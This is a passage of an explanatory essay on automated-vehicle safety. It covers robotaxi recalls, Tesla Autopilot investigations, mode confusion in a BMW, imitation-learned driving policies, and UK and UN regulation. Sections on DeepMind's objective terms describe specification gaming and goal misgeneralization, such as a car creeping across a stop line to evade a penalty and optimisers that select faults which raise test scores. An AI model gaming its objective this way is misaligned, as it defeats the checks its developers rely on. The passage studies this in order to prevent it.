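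Each car in this example does what its developers specified, and the rule is sensible for a single car. The necessary behaviour differs from the specified behaviour only because of what the other cars are doing. ISO's 2019 example of adaptive cruise control, where small delays build up along a line of cars, is similar. Developers who specify and test one vehicle at a time are likely to miss both problems.

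Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check that would sometimes have been useful at junctions. Waymo has to weigh a small risk at each junction against the harm done by a hundred stationary cars, and that harm is difficult to measure. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which San Francisco's fire department reported interference from robotaxis. None definitively led to an injury, but delaying a fire engine by two minutes may cause harm that no one can trace to the car in its way.

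### When drivers expect something else

A system can behave as specified and still be dangerous if the driver expects it to do more. ISO's note on intended behaviour allows for such a mismatch, and NHTSA's findings on Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, show how serious it can be.

NHTSA's investigation EA22-002 began with Teslas that ran into stationary emergency vehicles. Koopman and Widen attribute 14 or more crashes, 15 injuries and one death to this pattern. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes of various kinds and sorted 467 of them into patterns. In 211 of these 467, the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

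NHTSA explained that Autopilot worked in a wide range of conditions but did little to make sure the driver was paying attention. This left a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

Tesla's position, as Koopman and Widen summarise it, is that the design intent was for the *driver* to avoid such collisions. On that view, a car that fails to brake for a fire engine is consistent with its specification. But the specification relied on drivers continuing to watch a machine that usually managed without them. Uber had relied on the same assumption in Tempe in 2018. ISO would class the inattention as indirect misuse.

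Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 (recall 23V-838) and sent them an update with more warnings and checks. NHTSA closed its inquiry and opened another, RQ24-009, the same day to find out whether the update was enough. Cars with the update had been in further crashes, and drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy. As Koopman and Widen describe it, the recall addressed a pattern of losses rather than a single reproducible fault. That makes it hard to define a successful remedy except by a fall in crashes.

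### A driver, an accelerator and a car that did not respond

The Dutch research organisation TNO tried to find such mismatches before they cause accidents. van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, asked whether an approval authority could use SOTIF methods to look for mode confusion, in which a driver misunderstands what mode the car is in or what that mode can do. (An HMI is a human-machine interface, such as a dashboard display.)

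The team began with the owner's manual of a BMW 740d, which has driving modes from level 0 to level 3. It drew a diagram of the modes and the transitions between them. For two of these transitions, it traced every signal between car and driver and asked how each could go wrong. For example, the driver might miss or misread a warning light, and the car might miss or misread what the driver does. Finally, test drivers drove the car on roads around Düsseldorf.

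According to the manual, the car "automatically" offers its hands-off mode when the conditions are right, so the team assumed that the car would switch to this mode by itself. On the road, the display only showed that the mode was ready, and the car did not switch until the driver let go of the wheel. The team were specialists who had studied the manual, so ordinary owners will probably make the same mistake.

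In the most instructive case, a driver switched on the level 3 mode for motorway queues. A few seconds later, the traffic ahead sped up and the car signalled him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, as most people would with a growing gap in front of them, but the car did not respond. In this mode the accelerator has no effect unless the car detects that the driver is holding the steering wheel, and his hands were touching it too lightly to register.

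That was the intended behaviour, and it agrees with UNECE R157, the international regulation for such systems. Under R157, a driver can take over by pressing the accelerator only if he is also holding the wheel. The rule is sensible because a driver's foot may slip. But this driver believed he had taken control when the car still required him to do so, and meanwhile the traffic moved away. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that if this is an insufficiency, the regulation is part of the cause. They suggest that the car could tell the driver to grip the wheel. This seems clearly better than giving no prompt, and it keeps the protection against a slipping foot.

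On another drive, the car displayed "Personal Pilot ending soon" ahead of roadworks, without a countdown. The driver was watching the road and took over promptly when the alarm sounded. A driver who was reading emails might have thought "soon" left enough time to finish an email before taking over.

This was a pilot study, so it can show that such misunderstandings occur but not how often. Other drivers in the same tests took over without trouble when they had no urgent need to accelerate or brake. The team examined only two switches in detail and did not estimate the risk of harm. The team also acknowledges that its list of test cases probably omitted conditions that would reveal further problems. Still, the method starts from a manual anyone can read, and finding two insufficiencies in a few seconds of level 3 driving is a good result.

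Earlier studies that the team reviewed had similar findings. The researcher Mica Endsley kept notes on her own Tesla Model S for six months and found that mode confusion was her most frequent problem. In a 2020 road study, drivers sometimes believed that the car was steering when it was only controlling the speed, or doing nothing. Several noticed their mistake only when the researchers told them. None of these episodes led to a dangerous situation, according to van der Ploeg and colleagues, and the drivers knew that someone was observing them.

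### Fewer crashes on average

A list of failures gives a lopsided picture of robotaxis, because uneventful rides don't lead to investigation reports. Waymo's crash statistics are impressive and needed for balance. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures, which are 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief, who said when announcing the recall that the cars have "12 times fewer" injury crashes with pedestrians. This matches the 92 per cent figure, since a twelfth is about 8 per cent.

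Waymo's own researchers described the method in a 2025 journal article that covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in four cities. They divided the number of crashes by the distance driven and compared the result with a rate for human drivers in the same areas, which they estimated from police records and corrected for the many crashes that people never report. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the difference was again 92 per cent.

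Over those 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars very probably injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have, counting injuries from all causes, including ones nobody had thought of. The company is assessing itself, the correction for unreported crashes is an estimate, and Koopman and Widen consider it difficult to find a fair baseline for any such comparison. But the difference would disappear only if the rate for human drivers were twelve times too high, which is hard to believe.

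The same method is less useful for deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the formula in ISO's 2019 edition, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower.

The average crash rate also barely reflects some systematic gaps. An illegal pass of a school bus adds nothing to it unless the car hits someone. Suppose each pass had a one in a hundred chance of injuring a child, which most parents would consider appalling. There would still be a 79 per cent chance that 23 passes injured nobody and left the crash rate no worse. But the risk would be concentrated on one group of people, at predictable times and places, and every car with the same software would pose it.

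An average also does not show who bears the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of the 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency services, so one would expect more encounters there. But a city-wide rate could not reveal this concentration, whatever its cause.

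After the October 2023 crash, Cruise's chief executive decided against taking the fleet off the road. Koopman reports that the executive justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and pointing to the cars' overall safety record. However good that record was, it had no bearing on what the other cars would do with a person under them. They all ran the same collision software, and Cruise later said that 100 per cent of them had the defect.

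Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA has traditionally looked at specific behaviours rather than overall averages. Waymo could therefore recall 3,067 vehicles and cite its safety record in the same statement without contradicting itself. The record is a reason to keep the cars on the road while Waymo repairs them, but it does not justify letting them pass school buses in the meantime.

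## Learned driving systems and the search for an outside yardstick (2018 to 2026)

The maker of the recalled cars had programmed them to roll through stop signs, and engineers could therefore find the rule and delete it. A car can also learn the habit from recordings of human drivers, in which case no line of code contains it and it is hard to say whether the behaviour was intended. The AI company DeepMind published a vocabulary for this kind of problem in 2018. Regulators have since looked for a way to judge, independently of the developer's specification, what a car needed to do.

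### A rolling stop that nobody wrote

Suppose a company trains a driving policy, the part of the software that chooses what the car does next, by imitation. It records what human drivers saw and did, then adjusts a neural network until its choices resemble theirs as closely as possible. One simple measure of the difference is the squared error

L = Σ (vᵢ − π(sᵢ))²

where sᵢ is a recorded situation, vᵢ is the speed the driver chose, and π(sᵢ) is the speed the network chooses.

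Suppose the recordings include 1,000 approaches to stop signs at quiet junctions. In 800 of them the driver rolls over the line at 10 km/h, and in 200 the driver stops. If nothing in the camera images distinguishes the two groups, the average speed, 8 km/h, gives the smallest total squared error. The trained car therefore rolls over every line at 8 km/h, which is illegal and which no driver did. A policy that learned the whole range of human choices would do a little better and stop at about one sign in five.

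The company then tests the car on recordings it kept out of training. Most of those drivers rolled over the line too, so the car scores well. An argument based on that score is misleading in the way Poddey and colleagues warned about, because the training and the test both assume that the car should do what drivers usually do.

The company has expressed what it wants in several places, and they disagree:

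| Place | What it implies at a stop sign |
| --- | --- |
| Product description | Obey the law, so stop |
| Training data | Four drivers in five roll |
| Training objective | Resemble those drivers |
| Tests | Resemble some other drivers |

The network has a performance insufficiency if the product description is the specification. If the specification instead consists of the data and the objective, the car shows its intended behaviour and the specification itself is insufficient. ISO 21448's definitions allow either reading, but engineers who adopt the first may train the network to imitate drivers more accurately, which would preserve the rolling stop.

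Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain why a better test is hard to build. In perception, an error is a difference from the ground truth, such as a pedestrian the detector missed. Prediction and planning have no ground truth. A prediction should reflect the range of likely futures, so ruling out a plausible turn by another car is an error even if that car then drives straight. A plan can only be better or worse, or closer to or further from "a desired policy", which a company that relies on imitation may never have written down.

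Repairing the car is also difficult. The company could delete the 800 rolling stops from the data, but if most of the other 200 drivers stopped because somebody was coming, the network may learn to stop for traffic instead of for signs. The company could add a penalty for crossing the line without stopping, but then it has to define stopping. If any speed below 1 km/h counts, the network may learn to creep across at 0.9 km/h. Or the company could add a hand-written rule that overrides the network at stop signs, similar to the formal traffic rules that researchers have been writing since 2017. People can read and dispute such a rule, but they have to think of every situation that needs one.

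Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that when a system needs very high confidence, testing is not enough and engineers must also thoroughly understand its internal design. An engineer could understand the programmed rolling stop by reading its code, but could not find the learned one by looking at any single parameter, because it is spread across a great many of them.

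### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished the ideal, design and revealed specifications of an AI system. A later DeepMind paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), restates them as objectives. The ideal objective ("wishes") describes the good behaviour designers have in mind, the design objective ("blueprint") is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective ("behaviour") best describes what happens.

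The ideal objective for the imitating car might be to take people home safely and legally, while the design objective is to resemble recorded drivers. The revealed objective might be to cross the line at 8 km/h unless something is coming.

A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, in which the system scores well on the designers' measure without doing what they wanted, such as by creeping across the line at 0.9 km/h. A gap between the design and revealed objectives leads to goal misgeneralization, in which the training signal is correct but the system learns a different goal that also fits the training data. The car that learned to stop for traffic would be an example if every driver in its filtered data had stopped at every sign. *Goal Misgeneralization* warns that such behaviour can do more harm because it is coherent and competent. The car brakes smoothly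 and waits its turn whenever other cars are around, which gives testers good reason to trust it, but it would not stop at a sign if the only other road user were a cyclist hidden behind a hedge.

The three terms resemble those that the Bosch engineers published the following year, but they don't match exactly.

| DeepMind, 2018 | Closest term from Bosch, 2019 | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
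| Ideal | Aimed purpose, and loosely necessary behaviour | Designers can wish for something that harms others |
| Design | The specified part of expected behaviour | Covers how people build the system, not what they predict it will do |
| Revealed | Effective behaviour | An objective inferred from behaviour, and several may fit |

The first difference matters for the cars programmed to make rolling stops. If their maker wanted them to roll, the ideal, design and revealed objectives all agreed, so there would be no gap in DeepMind's terms, even though the law required a full stop. The cars still fell short of necessary behaviour, which includes what people outside the company can reasonably demand.

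The second difference is that DeepMind's design specification is very broad, and in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) it includes the training environment, the reward and the learning algorithm. This suits a learned policy better than the car industry's idea of a specification as a set of written requirements. But DeepMind's split has no term for what developers believe the finished system will do, which is central to expected behaviour. Engineers choose tests and safety measures based on that belief, so a false belief can be dangerous even when the design objective is sound.

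*Expectation Alignment* (2024) fills much of this gap. In its account, a person accepts a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise, if every policy they think it could produce would meet their expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the robot leaves an expectation unmet. A person can accept a misspecified reward because their model of the world differs from the robot's. For example, an engineer who pictures freshly painted roads might penalise the car for crossing a stop line without stopping, believing that every optimal policy will then stop at stop signs. On a road with a worn line, the car does not detect the line, so it incurs no penalty and drives on.

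In one example from the paper, no reward function meets the person's expectations in both models, so looking for a single "true" one makes no sense. The engineer would first have to correct the model of the road. Poddey and colleagues reached a similar position by treating the context as part of what developers expect.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, divides the problem differently. It separates a requirement gap, between what people intend and what they state, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real world. Zave and Jackson had already made much the same division in their work on requirements. The paper adds an evaluation gap, which exists when a check accepts a program that breaks its stated requirements even in the assumed environment. It also explains why optimisation makes these gaps worse. A human programmer who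 shares the tester's false assumption will produce a faulty program by accident, but an optimiser tries many versions and keeps whichever scores best, so it tends to select faults that raise the score.

### Risks of the road and risks of learning

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) warn against blaming machine learning too quickly when a learned policy hits a pedestrian. Much of the difficulty comes from the open context, which a car with hand-written rules would also face. They want engineers to distinguish this source of risk from risks that are specific to AI, such as a network whose output changes sharply after a tiny change in its input. They also complain that research, standards and regulation separate "AI" from "non-AI" problems too strictly, so engineers overlook work they could do for both.

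Their example is a pedestrian about to step out between two parked vehicles. They first consider the car's behaviour, regardless of its cause. Staying in lane while driving too fast to brake in time is hazardous, and collisions with vulnerable road users must not happen. They then look for causes. In their SOTIF analysis, the specification omits hidden areas that could contain pedestrians, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Their remedy is to include hidden areas in the car's model of the world and to require an ability they call "responding to occluded vulnerable road users".

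None of this depends on how the company builds the car. If the company uses learned models for perception and decisions, the same omission becomes a gap in how the models' inputs are defined, and the team derives a new requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. A fault in how the trained network uses those labels would be specific to AI.

Nolte and colleagues take this division from work by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, who separate the argument about a model's inputs and task from the arguments about its data and its performance. In their 2025 paper, Nolte and colleagues argue that any system on a public road needs the first argument, while the other two apply only to AI. They also respond to Philip Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee", a common model of development in which each level of specification has a matching level of tests, by arguing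 that the open context had already broken it.

The reply is partly convincing, since the old crossing rules failed without any machine learning. But the two sources of risk are hard to separate in a policy trained by imitation, because the same data record the world, show the network what to do and determine its parameters. If the recordings contain few drivers slowing for parked vans, the company has both failed to describe the road and trained the network badly. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may have no place for the label "hidden area". The company could add recordings of careful drivers, but the network might learn to slow down on streets with trees if those drivers were recorded there.

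Koopman and Widen give another case that is hard to classify. If too few people in the training data wear yellow, a car may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or fail to recognise a person at all. This is an open-context problem because the developers did not know that yellow clothing was relevant. But a person who had never seen yellow overalls would still recognise someone wearing them, so the failure also has to do with how the network learned.

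The separation is therefore more useful for organising work than for explaining a crash. It lets a team analyse hazardous behaviour once, before its specialists in hardware faults, sensors and AI each look for causes. Nolte and colleagues present this as a position, illustrate it with a hypothetical case, and exclude systems that keep learning by themselves on the road. They also say nobody has yet fully connected descriptions of behaviour with the specific needs of AI development.

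### Requirements that come from somewhere else

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. It defines an AI model as one that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". By that definition, the learned rolling stop comes from an AI model and the programmed rolling stop does not. The definition is narrower than the one in the EU's AI Act, under which, as Nolte and colleagues point out, any sufficiently complex set of rules could count as AI.

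ISO/PAS 8800 covers the development of the AI component and the monitoring of its performance throughout its life. It assumes that a team has already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle and written the vehicle's requirements. The team must be able to trace the AI's requirements back to those of the vehicle, but Nolte and colleagues find no specific method for this in the standard. ISO 26262 had left a similar gap at the start of its process.

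Requirements for AI components also need numbers. "Detect pedestrians reliably" gives a network's developers no measurable target, and a score averaged over a dataset does not show how often the car will hit someone. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, for example, work backwards from a hazardous behaviour, such as braking too late, to the patterns of error that would cause it, then set an upper limit on how often each pattern may occur. This works for a detector, but it starts from the intended driving policy, so it cannot help a company whose policy consists only of examples.

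ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated vehicles at levels 3 and 4. A developer would look to it and ISO 21448 for help with the vehicle-level requirements that, under ISO/PAS 8800, are assumed to be already set. ISO was still revising ISO 21448 in July 2026, so the 2022 text, which allows two readings of the learned rolling stop, remains in force.

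Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, reviewed 51 papers on SOTIF and noted a lack of standardised conditions for specifying the intended functionality. Developers therefore have to keep adjusting their specifications to what happens on real roads and to differences in driving between cultures.

### The careful and competent driver

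Lawmakers have turned to asking what a good human driver would have done, a comparison that does not require a specification. British criminal law already used this comparison. A person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to machines. The British government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". Under the Act, "safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. A car could therefore still qualify if it might occasionally misread a stop sign, but it should not if it rolls through nearly all of them.

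The government must publish a statement of safety principles for judging what is acceptable. Parliament gave these principles two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them. The government opened a call for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned at the time to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

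The United Nations rules on automated driving use almost the same phrase. A system must not expose people to unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The rules cover systems from level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

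The UN's vehicle forum approved two sets of rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries that don't, such as the United States.

In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called No. 185 a draft, although UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected the new rules to enter into force in roughly a month. No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It would take effect on adoption, around the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The Global Technical Regulation also has to be brought into national law in each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for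 a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that participants are expected to begin this process for all or part of such a text, and must give notice if they find that they cannot.

Neither text defines the good driver by a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global rules set no single performance threshold. Manufacturers instead have to present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The forum's own record, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describes rules that rely more on the safety case, audited safety management and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests.

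Someone still has to decide what a good driver would have done. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept of a good driver and allow for national differences, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The guidance mentions comparing the car with a reference driver, such as a mathematical model or data from real drivers, or with a description of good behaviour. Under a related proposal in the same document, neither approach would be presumed better, and manufacturers could combine them.

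The choice can reverse the verdict, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian between the parked vehicles, here with invented figures. She steps out 14 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 40 km/h. The car responds in 0.5 seconds and a human driver in 1 second, and both then brake at 6 m/s².

| Who is driving | Speed when she steps out | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The automated car | 40 km/h | Hits her at 17 km/h |
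| A reference driver who starts at the car's speed | 40 km/h | Hits her at 34 km/h |
| A driver who had slowed down for the parked vehicles | 25 km/h | Stops 3 metres short |

The car looks excellent compared with a human driver who meets the hazard at the same speed, but it fails compared with one who had already slowed down. A reference model that starts when the hazard appears takes the car's speed as given, although that speed may be the mistake. A description of good behaviour would be more likely to include slowing down, but only if the people who wrote it had thought of hidden pedestrians. An approval authority should therefore ask what the reference driver was doing before the emergency.

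Comparison with a careful human driver is also a weak test when the driver and the car can perceive different things. A sensor on the car's roof may detect a child behind a van whom a human driver could not see. If the car detects her and does nothing, the human driver's limits are a poor excuse. The opposite problem arises when a human driver would have understood something the car cannot, such as a wave from the kerb. The careful driver is a minimum standard that the public can understand, but necessary behaviour may sometimes have to exceed it.

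SOTIF work remains part of the evidence under the UN rules. For instance, draft guidance recorded by GlobalAutoRegs refers to China's SOTIF standard, GB/T 43267, in connection with a manufacturer's safety policy. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

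### Better on average

Positive risk balance is a simpler yardstick. Automated driving meets it by causing less harm overall than human driving would have. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017, alongside other restrictions such as a ban on choosing victims by their personal characteristics. Koopman and Widen observe that the industry usually picks out the risk balance and omits the other restrictions.

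This yardstick measures only a total, so it cannot show what a car should have done at a particular stop sign, and it treats rolling stops as a problem only if they raise that total. The result also depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. Suppose all drivers together cause 3 injury crashes per million kilometres, and sober, attentive ones cause 2. A fleet that causes 2.5 has a positive balance against all drivers but a negative one against the sober, attentive group. That group is closer to the "careful and competent" driver, but accident records rarely separate drivers this way.

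Koopman and Widen argue that a good average is not enough for acceptable safety. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves all road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If there had been 100 deaths, including 15 pedestrians, there would now be 50, including 30 pedestrians. People who may never have chosen to ride in an automated car would bear much more of the risk. In another case, an automated car rolls through stop signs when the junction is clear, and a study finds that this prevents rear-end collisions. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still call the risk unreasonable, because the car automates breaking the law.

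Koopman and Widen also doubt that developers can find enough hazards before release. If 10,000 different hazards each occurred once in a billion kilometres, one of them would occur every 100,000 kilometres on average, and finding and fixing a hundred would reduce that rate by only 1 per cent. ISO 21448 provides for improvement after release, but they object that it still presumes a car is free of unreasonable risk when it first goes on sale.

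They propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, which are limits drawn from the requirements of everyone the system might affect. One would normally limit total risk. Others could forbid particular behaviour or patterns of harm. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no danger of a collision. Losses would include harm to society at large, such as a blocked ambulance. Safety would also no longer be limited to a specified environment, so a car would still need to respond acceptably to sudden heavy rain outside its operational design domain.

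A constraint decides individual cases much more clearly than an average does. In this case, a constraint required the car to stop at the stop sign whether or not anyone was coming.

People who prefer statistical criteria reply that delay also leads to deaths, though its victims are harder to identify. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that allowing cars only slightly safer than the average driver would, in most of the futures they modelled, save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and cars available now would prevent 200 of those deaths a year. Cars that satisfy every constraint would prevent 300 a year but arrive five years later. Waiting would lead to 1,000 more deaths over those five years, and the better cars would need ten years to make up the difference, even if the earlier ones never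 improved.

Statistical criteria can also be more detailed than a single total. A regulator could require that deaths fall among pedestrians as well as overall, which would rule out the case in which pedestrian deaths double. Reaching a confident result would then take more driving. If one road death in six is a pedestrian's, showing that a fleet kills fewer pedestrians takes roughly six times the distance needed for deaths overall, using the same method.

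The reply is weaker on the rolling stop. If the study of rear-end collisions were right, a consistent statistician would say that the law should change. Perhaps it should, but a company that decides this alone changes what other people can expect on the road. Pedestrians step out at a stop sign because they expect cars to stop there, and data from a few automated cars cannot show how often pedestrians would be hit if most cars rolled through. The argument about delay does not help much either, since a manufacturer can often correct a known fault like this without taking its cars off the road for years.

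The constraints also pose a difficulty, because someone has to write the list. A fire department might want stopped robotaxis out of the traffic lane, while cyclists want them out of the cycle lane. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion and do not explain how to settle such conflicts. Like any specification, the list can also be incomplete, so a car that meets every constraint may still hit people for a reason nobody foresaw. Those collisions would eventually show up in crash statistics, which is a good reason to keep a limit on total risk among the constraints.
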